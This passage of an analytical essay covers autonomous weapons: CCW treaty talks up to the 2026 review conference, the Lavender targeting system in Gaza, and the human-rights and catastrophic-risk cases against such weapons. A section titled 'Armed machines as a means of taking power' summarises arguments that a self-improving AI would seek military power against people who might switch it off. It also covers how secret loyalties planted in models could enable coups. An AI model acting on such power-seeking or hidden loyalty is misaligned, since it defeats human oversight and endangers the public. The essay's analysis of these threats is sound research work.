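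Whether any of these weapons counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The most widely negotiated one comes from experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). According to a summary in a Japanese news article (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026), the definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and may cause death, but excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the moment.

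By that definition, the usual Ukrainian drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot has chosen the target. The Harpy probably is one, which would mean armies had fielded autonomous weapons by the 1990s. If only machines that select people count, the first such killing probably happened between 2020 and 2025, but nobody can name the day or the victim. Landmines are harder to classify. They have killed people since the nineteenth century without anyone choosing the individual victim, but a mine explodes when someone steps on it and does not search for targets.

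### Whether anything followed

There is little sign that thirty years of Harpy drones have made it easier to hand other grave decisions to machines, as they should have if the norm argument were right in its broad form. Banks and employers automated lending and hiring to save money, and would presumably have done so without the Harpy. Nuclear-armed states still mostly promise that humans will decide on nuclear use, and even the Soviet designers of Perimeter kept people in the final step.

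Precedent seems to matter more from one weapon to another, since any new rule must allow the systems that armies have already accepted. Aguirre says nobody he knows of has proposed banning automated defences on ships. The United States told the 2026 CCW conference that autonomous functions can reduce danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, 日本時事新聞 reports. Campaigners have therefore shifted from opposing machines that fire by themselves to opposing machines that select people as targets or behave unpredictably.

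Countries have sometimes reversed the precedent set by using a weapon. They prohibited the use of poison gas in 1925, after the First World War, and many banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after decades of use. These examples offer less reassurance about autonomous weapons than they seem to, because autonomy becomes more valuable to an army as jamming spreads, whereas gas was never reliable enough to win wars.

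Good precedents haven't spread far either. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. The ban now has 111 parties, according to 日本時事新聞, and it is the kind of line Aguirre wants. But the CCW's members have adopted no new protocol since 2003, and it is hard to think of another technology that governments gave up because of the ban on blinding lasers. The norm argument is plausible for the next generation of weapons, but its extension to AI in general rests on analogy.

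### Autonomous weapons as practice for AI treaties

Aguirre puts more weight on the governance argument. He compares autonomous weapons with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds the same difficulties in both. Each country fears coming second. States keep their work secret and can't freely share details that might help others to do harm. Armed forces and governments are certain to be involved with weapons and may well be involved with AGI. People may fail to predict or control what the systems do. The systems are dangerous at first because they work poorly, and later because of what they can do.

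Countries get little practice with these problems in existing institutions. An AGI race would be about military power, but Aguirre points out that bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tend to leave military matters out of their AI discussions because agreement is easier without them.

He also thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest possible success, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and no strong interest group was pushing for them. The public still seems to dislike them. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, as Magnus Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The institute campaigns for such a treaty, so the survey's wording may have raised the figure, but earlier Ipsos polling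 in 28 countries also found broad opposition. The point about interest groups is out of date, since Ukraine and Russia now have large drone industries and armies that rely on them.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the countries that join it. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) applied the same rule to its drafts, and its *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

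Russia has used the rule on procedural questions as well as substantive ones. In 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for an annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, so the members met informally, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

Support for a treaty grew anyway. Forty-two countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Løvold lists the five opponents as the United States,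 Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China abstained. The committee did not specify a binding instrument, so some of the 163 may have wanted something weaker than a treaty.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). By the middle of the week 98 countries supported one, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

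Governments brought very different plans to the conference. The seven countries in the table are Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer chaired the committee responsible.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
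| Seven countries | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Japan had taken a similar position in 2024, preferring effective rules to legally binding ones and arguing that rules would work only if the countries with advanced technology took part. The seven countries on the other side wanted to settle the remaining disputes through negotiation because they thought more discussion would only repeat them.

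### What the conference decided

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries, but describes the drafts in enough detail for readers to follow what changed.

Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, they proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both were gone from the text, and the experts' task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

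Comparing those words with the group's earlier mandates, set out in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) documents, is the best way to see how much changed:

| Year of decision | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

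The experts' task has changed from elaborating measures to elaborating parts of a text, and then the text itself. The word "elaborate" does not show progress, because the 2021 mandate already used it. The experts must also recommend the text's legal status, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They have 20 days of meetings over two years, and any member can veto either the text or the recommendation.

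Reactions to this outcome varied widely. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that countries had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). His foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", while the Swiss news service Swissinfo saw only a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

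Swissinfo's account of the talks comes closest to being accurate. The experts have more to do than before, so the talks did not collapse. But after twelve years, the countries that wanted binding rules still had no promise that anyone would negotiate them.

### What the CCW's record implies for AI treaties

Autonomous weapons were supposed to be the easy case, so their failure so far is a bad sign for agreements on AGI. How bad depends on how likely the talks were to fail in any event. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the great powers are capable of agreeing binding limits on advanced AI. If they are, the CCW might have had a 30% chance of starting treaty negotiations by now, and if they are not, a 5% chance. Then:

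chance that they are capable, given that the talks failed = (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

With these invented figures, the failure lowers the estimate only from 50% to 42%, because consensus among 128 countries was unlikely either way. Someone who had expected the CCW to succeed should become much more pessimistic.

The failure to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons could also make AGI harder to govern. Governments have now seen that a country can block the agenda and refuse the word "negotiate" with few consequences, and they may remember this when they discuss AGI. Supporters of a treaty can negotiate outside the CCW and its consensus rule, as groups of willing countries did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and according to ThePrint, some European countries have recently withdrawn from the mine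 ban over threats from Russia. A mine treaty without the great powers can still get minefields cleared in the countries that join, but an AGI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to build AGI.

A badly designed treaty could be worse than none. Løvold reports that delegates at the conference discussed a text that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. The experts' September report already leans toward this approach. Under its provisions, armed forces should keep weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit their targets, area and duration, be able to stop them where feasible, and guard against automation bias. A government could formally comply with these sensible measures and change little. If diplomats later copied the approach for AGI, they might require a human signature on decisions that no human had time to examine.

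The lessons may also fail to transfer because drones and AGI differ in ways that matter for a treaty. Hundreds of workshops can build a drone, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether its software waits for a pilot. Training a leading AI model takes huge data centres that satellites can see and specialised chips that few companies make, so inspectors might have an easier job. Rivals also have a stronger common interest in preventing an AGI from escaping control, because it would threaten its own makers, whereas a drone that works as intended kills the enemy. Both differences suggest that failure with drones need not mean failure with AGI, and that success with drones would have proved less than Aguirre hopes.

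Some of the content of rules on autonomous weapons would also apply to AGI. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict, and its November statement cited signs that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users. Researchers have the same worry about AGI, and diplomats have already drafted language that addresses it. The prohibition would have been the most useful precedent available. According to the ICRC, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it had broad support among the experts but did not appear in their final report.

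Another objection is that officers who come to associate AI safety with a campaign against their weapons may stop listening to researchers who worry about catastrophe. Those researchers need armed forces to heed their advice on nuclear warning systems, testing and the security of AI models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began partly over lethal autonomous weapons, suggests that the danger is real. Aguirre would presumably reply that the Future of Life Institute seeks to ban only weapons that target people, and that officers want weapons they can predict and control. Nobody has measured how much goodwill the campaign has lost. The United States took a less hostile approach in 2023, when it launched a declaration on responsible military AI that more than 50 countries endorsed, but the declaration is voluntary, which makes it easier for countries to abandon than a binding agreement.

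### Armed machines as a means of taking power

The means argument would hold even if nobody ever treated autonomous weapons as a precedent. One version of it involves an AI using the weapons, and another involves people using them.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that almost any AI able to improve itself would seek military power, whatever its final goal. It would expect rivals, either people who might switch it off or other AIs with different goals, and would benefit from being able to defeat them or at least bargain from strength. Even an AI with benevolent goals might arm itself for this reason. How much military power it sought would depend on how fast it was improving and how many rivals it had. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this drive to merge with national defence, because an AI built by a military would gain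 power faster, but with distorted values.

Their argument is about incentives, and they have no examples to test it on. An objector might also say that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not need our drones, since it could hack, deceive or hire people. Drones would indeed make little difference to an AI that was nearly certain to win or to lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI tries to take power. The extra risk from armed machines is then:

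added risk = 10% × (chance of success with armed machines − chance without them)

| AI's abilities | Success without armed machines | Success with them | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 3% | 0.2 points |
| Middling | 20% | 30% | 1 point |
| Overwhelming | 95% | 97% | 0.2 points |

The figures are invented, but they show why autonomous weapons would matter most if AI became dangerous gradually. The weapons would matter less if they had no network connection through which an AI could take them over, and armies have their own reasons to guard against such a takeover.

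The version about people is less speculative, because people already stage coups. Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted roughly 490 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Plotters need soldiers to obey, and sometimes soldiers don't. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, troops carried out their orders so half-heartedly that parliament could meet and vote to end it. The Constitutional Court later gave the troops part of the credit.

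In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could order that military AI be loyal to him personally and use it to replace officers who might refuse his orders. Someone at an AI company, or a foreign spy, could give a model a secret loyalty that carried over to the systems armies later built with it. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into other people's weapons.

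Coup plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks. This partly answers the objection that drones still depend on large numbers of people. Russia's drone forces need so many because they are fighting along a long front. Holding a capital for three days would take fewer people, though some would still have to load, charge and repair the machines.

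Most coups have not threatened humanity's future. The danger is greatest in a country that leads the world in AI, because a ruler there who needed neither soldiers nor workers might never lose power. No one knows how likely a single coup is to lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

Armed machines might make coups harder. Human soldiers carried out all of those 490 attempts, and a machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would be no use to a rebellious general. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and want developers to search models for secret loyalties. Aguirre points out that a weapon able to disobey its commander may do so when it shouldn't, while one that cannot disobey removes an old obstacle to atrocities. A narrow set of refusals, checked by independent testers, seems better than either extreme, but the machine would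 have to recognise a coup while both sides claimed to be the lawful government.

The talks in Geneva will not settle this, because the CCW applies to armed conflict, including civil war, but explicitly not to riots and other internal disturbances, which is how most coups would begin. Even the strongest protocol its members could adopt would leave a government free to buy armed robots for its police. National laws would have to limit that, for example by dividing command of the machines among several people so that nobody controls them all.

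## The human-rights case and how it differs

Human Rights Watch, a nonprofit that investigates abuses around the world, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons that covers police forces as well as armies. Such a treaty could limit the armed police robots that the CCW leaves out, though preventing coups is not the group's main reason for wanting it. Human Rights Watch asks whether a killing by a machine would violate the victim's rights, while researchers on catastrophic risk ask whether military AI raises the chance of disasters that might kill millions. Both groups want humans to stay in control, but they would prohibit different things.

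Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who advised the UN on unlawful killings, brought the issue to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He asked governments to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. He granted that robots would not kill out of fear, anger or revenge, but wrote that letting them decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they saved lives on average.

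*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), published by Human Rights Watch and written with a human-rights clinic at Harvard Law School, argues that autonomous weapons threaten six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy (a victim's ability to obtain justice and compensation). The concern about assembly applies mainly to police use. A machine might fail to tell a peaceful protester from a violent one, and fear of it might deter people from protesting. Privacy is at risk because developers might need data from mass surveillance to train the weapons.

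The International Committee of the Red Cross bases its case more on the laws of war than on human-rights law, but it reaches a similar conclusion. During the CCW conference in November, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

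### Target recommendation in Gaza

The best-known example of the harm these organisations fear involves a decision-support system, which recommends targets to people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

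According to the officers, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before a strike, in many cases only to check that the target was male. They did this even though the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recounts that one officer described himself as a rubber stamp.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these figures do not give a death toll.

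The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records. The officers spoke anonymously, but six of them described the system in detail, and some admitted conduct that reflected badly on them. Officers under pressure may also have acted less strictly than the army's written rules required. Human Rights Watch separately found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

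A ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped any of this, because people approved the attacks. Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote that humans still made the final decisions. It has since joined Stop Killer Robots in asking for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Deciding what counts as a basis is difficult. An analyst might use AI to translate an intercepted phone call and then spend a week checking the result against other evidence, which is very different from approving a name in 20 seconds.

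The campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is another example besides Gaza. American forces reportedly used Maven, a targeting platform that included Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets. Human Rights Watch reports that some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for mistaken attacks and civilian deaths.

### Whether a machine can obey the laws of war

The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. A police officer may use lethal force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. In war, the laws of war largely determine which killings are arbitrary. The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, and to spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of *proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

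Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could follow these rules. It might misread someone's facial expression or tone of voice, and it could not calm a frightened person. People may also behave differently in front of a robot. If someone panics because a machine is pointing a gun at them, the machine might mistake the panic for a threat.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to save its own life, and it feels no desire to avenge a friend. If Arkin is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch answers that people can also respect the rights of others and understand the consequences when they do not. It also thinks software is unlikely ever to interpret human behaviour as well as a person does.

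That last prediction is a weak basis for a permanent ban, given how quickly AI has improved. The proportionality problem is harder to solve with better sensors. The law sets no number of civilian deaths that destroying a bridge can justify, so someone has to judge the particular bridge and the people at risk. Software could imitate past judgements, but some of those were unlawful.

A commander could avoid the problem by letting a weapon attack only where there are no civilians, for example at sea or in an empty desert. The argument from the laws of war therefore supports strict limits on where and when armies use autonomous weapons, but it is a weaker reason to ban them everywhere.

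Human Rights Watch's stronger argument is that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then excuse poor checks by saying it had no time. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. In 2025 the British army tested ASGARD, a system it said could cut the time needed to find and attack a target from hours or days to minutes. The need to stop a rocket crew about to fire may justify a quick check, but it would not justify a 20-second review of a name on a list, because the person was usually no more dangerous that minute than the next day.

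### Dignity

Human Rights Watch would object to an autonomous weapon even if it made no mistakes, because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. It identifies its victims by measurements such as heat, weight or sound, and so treats people as data. Heyns thought a human being should make each decision to kill and bear moral responsibility for it.

But artillery shells and cruise missiles don't recognise anyone's worth either, and a soldier who hates the enemy may show less respect than a machine would. If a civilian had to choose between a soldier with a 2% chance of killing her by mistake and a machine with a 1% chance, she might well choose the machine, and it is odd to protect her dignity by exposing her to the greater risk.

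Defenders of the dignity argument reply that the important thing is who decides, and when. An officer who orders an artillery strike has decided to attack the people at a certain place. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target hours after release, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because the commander who released the weapon had decided that it should kill people of a certain description in a certain area, and artillery officers often know little more than that about the people they fire at.

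The dignity argument will not convince someone who cares only about how many people die and how much they suffer, but it may be enough by itself for someone who thinks it matters how a decision to kill is made. No experiment could settle this disagreement. The dignity argument is the only one of these arguments that would justify banning a weapon that was always accurate and lawful.

### Who is responsible

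Human Rights Watch thinks autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap that denies victims their right to a remedy. A court can punish a soldier who murders a civilian, but it may be unable to convict the operator of an autonomous weapon that kills one, because criminal law usually requires that the operator intended or expected the death. Relatives who sue the programmers face legal obstacles too.

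Critics point out that a commander chose to use the autonomous weapon and that a state is legally responsible for what its forces do. Human accountability is also poor in practice. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime. A machine might make investigations easier, because it can record everything its sensors detect.

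Enforcement is already weak, but that doesn't justify making prosecution harder. An army can also keep a machine's records secret. But legislators could close much of the accountability gap by making it a crime to use a weapon without understanding what it is likely to do. The gap would remain where a commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still did something nobody could have predicted, because punishing the commander would be unfair. The accountability argument is therefore most persuasive against unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC already wants to prohibit.

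In Gaza somebody approved each strike, so there was no gap of this kind. But it would be hard to divide the blame for a mistaken attack among an officer who looked at a name for 20 seconds, the commanders who allowed such short reviews and the engineers who built the system.

### Bias in choosing targets

Software can learn prejudices from its developers or its training data. Human Rights Watch considers how this might affect people of colour, men, women and people with disabilities. A weapon that recognises surrender by raised hands, for example, might shoot someone who cannot raise their arms. In the officers' account of Lavender, reviewers checked a target's sex on the assumption that a man was probably a militant, so human review added its own bias.

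People are biased too. Engineers can test a program on thousands of examples and correct it, which is much harder to do with an army. Human Rights Watch replies that users often cannot see how a system reached its answer, so they may not notice when it needs correcting. Data from one war may also mislead in another. Testing would answer part of this objection, but only if armies let independent experts do it.

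Small errors also become large ones when a system searches a whole population. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Software correctly marks 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else:

fighters marked = 30,000 × 0.9 = 27,000

others marked = 970,000 × 0.01 = 9,700

share of the list that is wrong = 9,700 ÷ 36,700 ≈ 26%

A developer could truthfully say that the software wrongly marked only 1% of innocent people, yet more than a quarter of the people on the list would be innocent. To reduce that share to 10%, the software could mark no more than about 0.3% of innocent people. If the errors fell mostly on one group, such as men who often change their phones, innocent members of that group would be in much greater danger than the average innocent person.

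### What each approach counts and prohibits

| | Human-rights and humanitarian organisations | Catastrophic-risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Each person whom a weapon may harm | Humanity as a whole, often including future generations |
| Use of probability | Risks to people matter, but a lower death toll does not excuse violating someone's rights | They multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do |
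| What they most want to stop | Autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control | AI that makes nuclear war or loss of control over AI more likely |
| Usual remedy | A binding treaty open to all countries | Human control of nuclear systems, better testing and agreements between rivals |

The two cases differ most over probability. In Aguirre's comparison of expected deaths, a tiny increase in the chance of nuclear war can outweigh the lives of 50,000 soldiers. No court could hear a complaint about such an increase, because if the war never happened there would be no victim to bring it. A human-rights lawyer can object to a single killing without showing that it made a larger disaster more likely.

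The two cases partly overlap. Human Rights Watch often bases its arguments on probable harm to civilians. Aguirre thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, whatever the expected number of deaths. Heyns also worried that states would go to war more readily if they risked fewer soldiers, an argument that catastrophic-risk researchers later made central.

Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would oblige countries to keep meaningful human control over all use of force. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that cannot operate under such control. It would allow other autonomous weapons, potentially including a ship's missile-defence gun, but regulate them, for instance by limiting where and how long they operate and by requiring that operators understand them and can intervene.

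Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants to ban weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice", and systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Without the words "in practice", a manufacturer could say that its drone targeted rifles or trucks and only happened to kill the people holding or driving them.

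The experts' draft at the CCW did not prohibit weapons that target people or mention human-rights law. Human Rights Watch (2026) still asked countries in September to adopt it, since negotiators could add both later. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others then insisted on removing material on ethics, explainability and predictability, the last of which would have mattered to both human-rights advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers.

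### Three test cases

Three examples show how little the two sets of rules overlap.

In one hypothetical case, a drone finds an enemy soldier who is fighting, identifies him correctly and kills him without hurting anyone else. No human chose him or approved the attack. The killing obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, so it is lawful and there is no crime for anyone to answer for. Human Rights Watch would still want the drone banned on the grounds that it violates the soldier's dignity. The death has almost no effect on existential risk, and a researcher who counted only expected deaths might prefer the drone if it kept a soldier on the other side out of danger. That researcher would become concerned if thousands of similar drones made war easier to start.

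In another scenario, AI software in an early-warning system reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening. The president believes the warning and orders retaliation. This is among the worst outcomes catastrophic-risk researchers can imagine. It also conflicts with human-rights law, since the UN Human Rights Committee declared in 2019 that using nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life. But the committee was judging the use of the weapons, not the software that misled the president. The software is not an autonomous weapon, and a human made the decision to retaliate.

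The last example is an unarmed robot that follows another country's missile submarines. It cannot hurt anyone and collects almost no private information at sea, so it is hard to name a person whose rights it violates. In terms of catastrophic risk, it may be more dangerous than the drone, because a country that fears losing its submarines may prepare to launch its missiles sooner.

| Example | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch |
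|---|---|---|
| Drone kills one soldier | Prohibits it | Does not apply |
| Warning software misleads a president | Does not apply | Permits it, because the president decides |
| Unarmed robot follows submarines | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Even if the campaign against killer robots succeeded completely, the two larger dangers would therefore remain. A rule on nuclear launch would not protect the soldier, and a narrow version would not prevent the false warning either. The UN General Assembly's demand for human oversight of nuclear command as a whole would come closer to preventing it, because it covers the systems that inform a president. Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium might also apply, if choosing where to retaliate counts as a targeting decision.

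Neither group has a rule that clearly covers the submarine tracker. The countries concerned could agree to keep such robots out of certain waters, but they would have trouble checking compliance, because a tracker is useful only if the other side cannot easily find it.

### Ruhl's criticism of the campaign for a ban

Christian Ruhl, who studied the subject for Founders Pledge, thinks donors should pay more attention to the warning software and the submarine tracker. Founders Pledge argues that the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian issues, while the few people who study automation bias, escalation and nuclear stability receive even less money. Ruhl also considers a binding ban harder to achieve than other measures. He would rather fund research and confidence-building measures, starting with the countries most likely to build the weapons, possibly in bilateral talks.

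The CCW's failure to agree on treaty negotiations in November supports Ruhl's doubts about a ban. Direct talks between the United States and China have produced only modest results, but they address a danger that a ban on anti-personnel weapons would not.

His argument is about where the next donation would do most good, so it doesn't show that the campaign for a ban is mistaken. Money for strategic research need not come from a human-rights organisation's budget. On feasibility, the ICRC replies that the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions are evidence that bans can work, and that acting before a weapon spreads is easier than acting afterwards.

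Campaigners could add that talks between the countries most likely to use these weapons leave out the people most likely to die from them. The reported victims of recent military AI include people in Gaza, Iran and Libya, and talks between the United States and China would represent none of them. Those two governments could agree on excellent safeguards against accidental war with each other and still use autonomous weapons freely against weaker opponents. Someone concerned only with existential risk might accept that bargain, but Human Rights Watch could hardly do so.

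### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. In 2023, after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors wrote that longtermism ignores the actual harm AI does today. They were writing about AI in general, but the complaint is especially strong when applied to war. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran.

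Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in 2025, in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that, among the public, concern about one kind of risk does not simply replace concern about the other. It is weaker evidence about diplomats, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money and sometimes have to choose between the two.

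Governments could also use the larger danger to avoid talking about the smaller one. A president gives up almost nothing by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, because no president wants to hand over that decision. A moratorium on AI in targeting would change how armies fight now. A government could make the nuclear promise, be praised for responsible leadership and go on approving targets in seconds. That would be a reason to press for both commitments, and it does not make the nuclear danger less real.

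Catastrophic-risk researchers can reply that nobody can repair the damage after a nuclear war, so prevention has to happen before there are victims. They can make this case without appealing to future generations, because a nuclear war would kill many of the people human-rights organisations exist to protect.

### Where the two approaches agree

Human-rights advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers both think it isn't enough for a human to press the button. Human Rights Watch says a system's speed and scale must stay within its users' cognitive capacities, and that life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice. Automation bias threatens the judgment of both an intelligence officer with 20 seconds to review a name and a president with a few minutes to assess a missile warning, and the same safeguards would help both.

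Human Rights Watch complains that armies adopt AI faster than they can test it and use the battlefield as a testing ground. Catastrophic-risk researchers also fear this erosion of safety margins. The ICRC warns that once autonomous weapons are common, the risks to "civilians and global security" will be far harder to contain.

Catastrophic-risk researchers and human-rights groups would no longer agree if autonomous weapons made war between great powers less likely. If a border guarded only by machines produced fewer dangerous crises than one guarded by soldiers, a catastrophic-risk researcher would have a reason to support using the machines. Human Rights Watch would still oppose machines that shot people who crossed the border. This disagreement is possible because countries appear to react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a crew, though most of the evidence concerns drones that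 people control.

### The survey of 272 experts

A large survey offers some evidence of how AI specialists rank these dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025.

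The experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk they said they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
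|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

These three risks tied for the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own aims. When the researchers asked all the experts which three risks worried them most, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, more than named any other risk.

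The experts' 21% estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 covers hacking and AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as autonomous weapons, so it isn't an estimate for autonomous weapons alone. Most of the experts' published comments on this category are about hacking. "Competitive dynamics" is also broad, since it includes commercial rivalry between AI companies as well as competition between states.

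The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as privacy or democracy. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten kinds of harm in all. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, doing about $125 billion of damage and killing fewer than 2,000 people. A cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

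At least one expert seems to have thought this had already happened. The expert treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more. Answers like this can raise an average a great deal. If eight of the 84 people who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks had put the chance of catastrophe at 100% for this reason, they would account for about 9.5 of the 21 percentage points.

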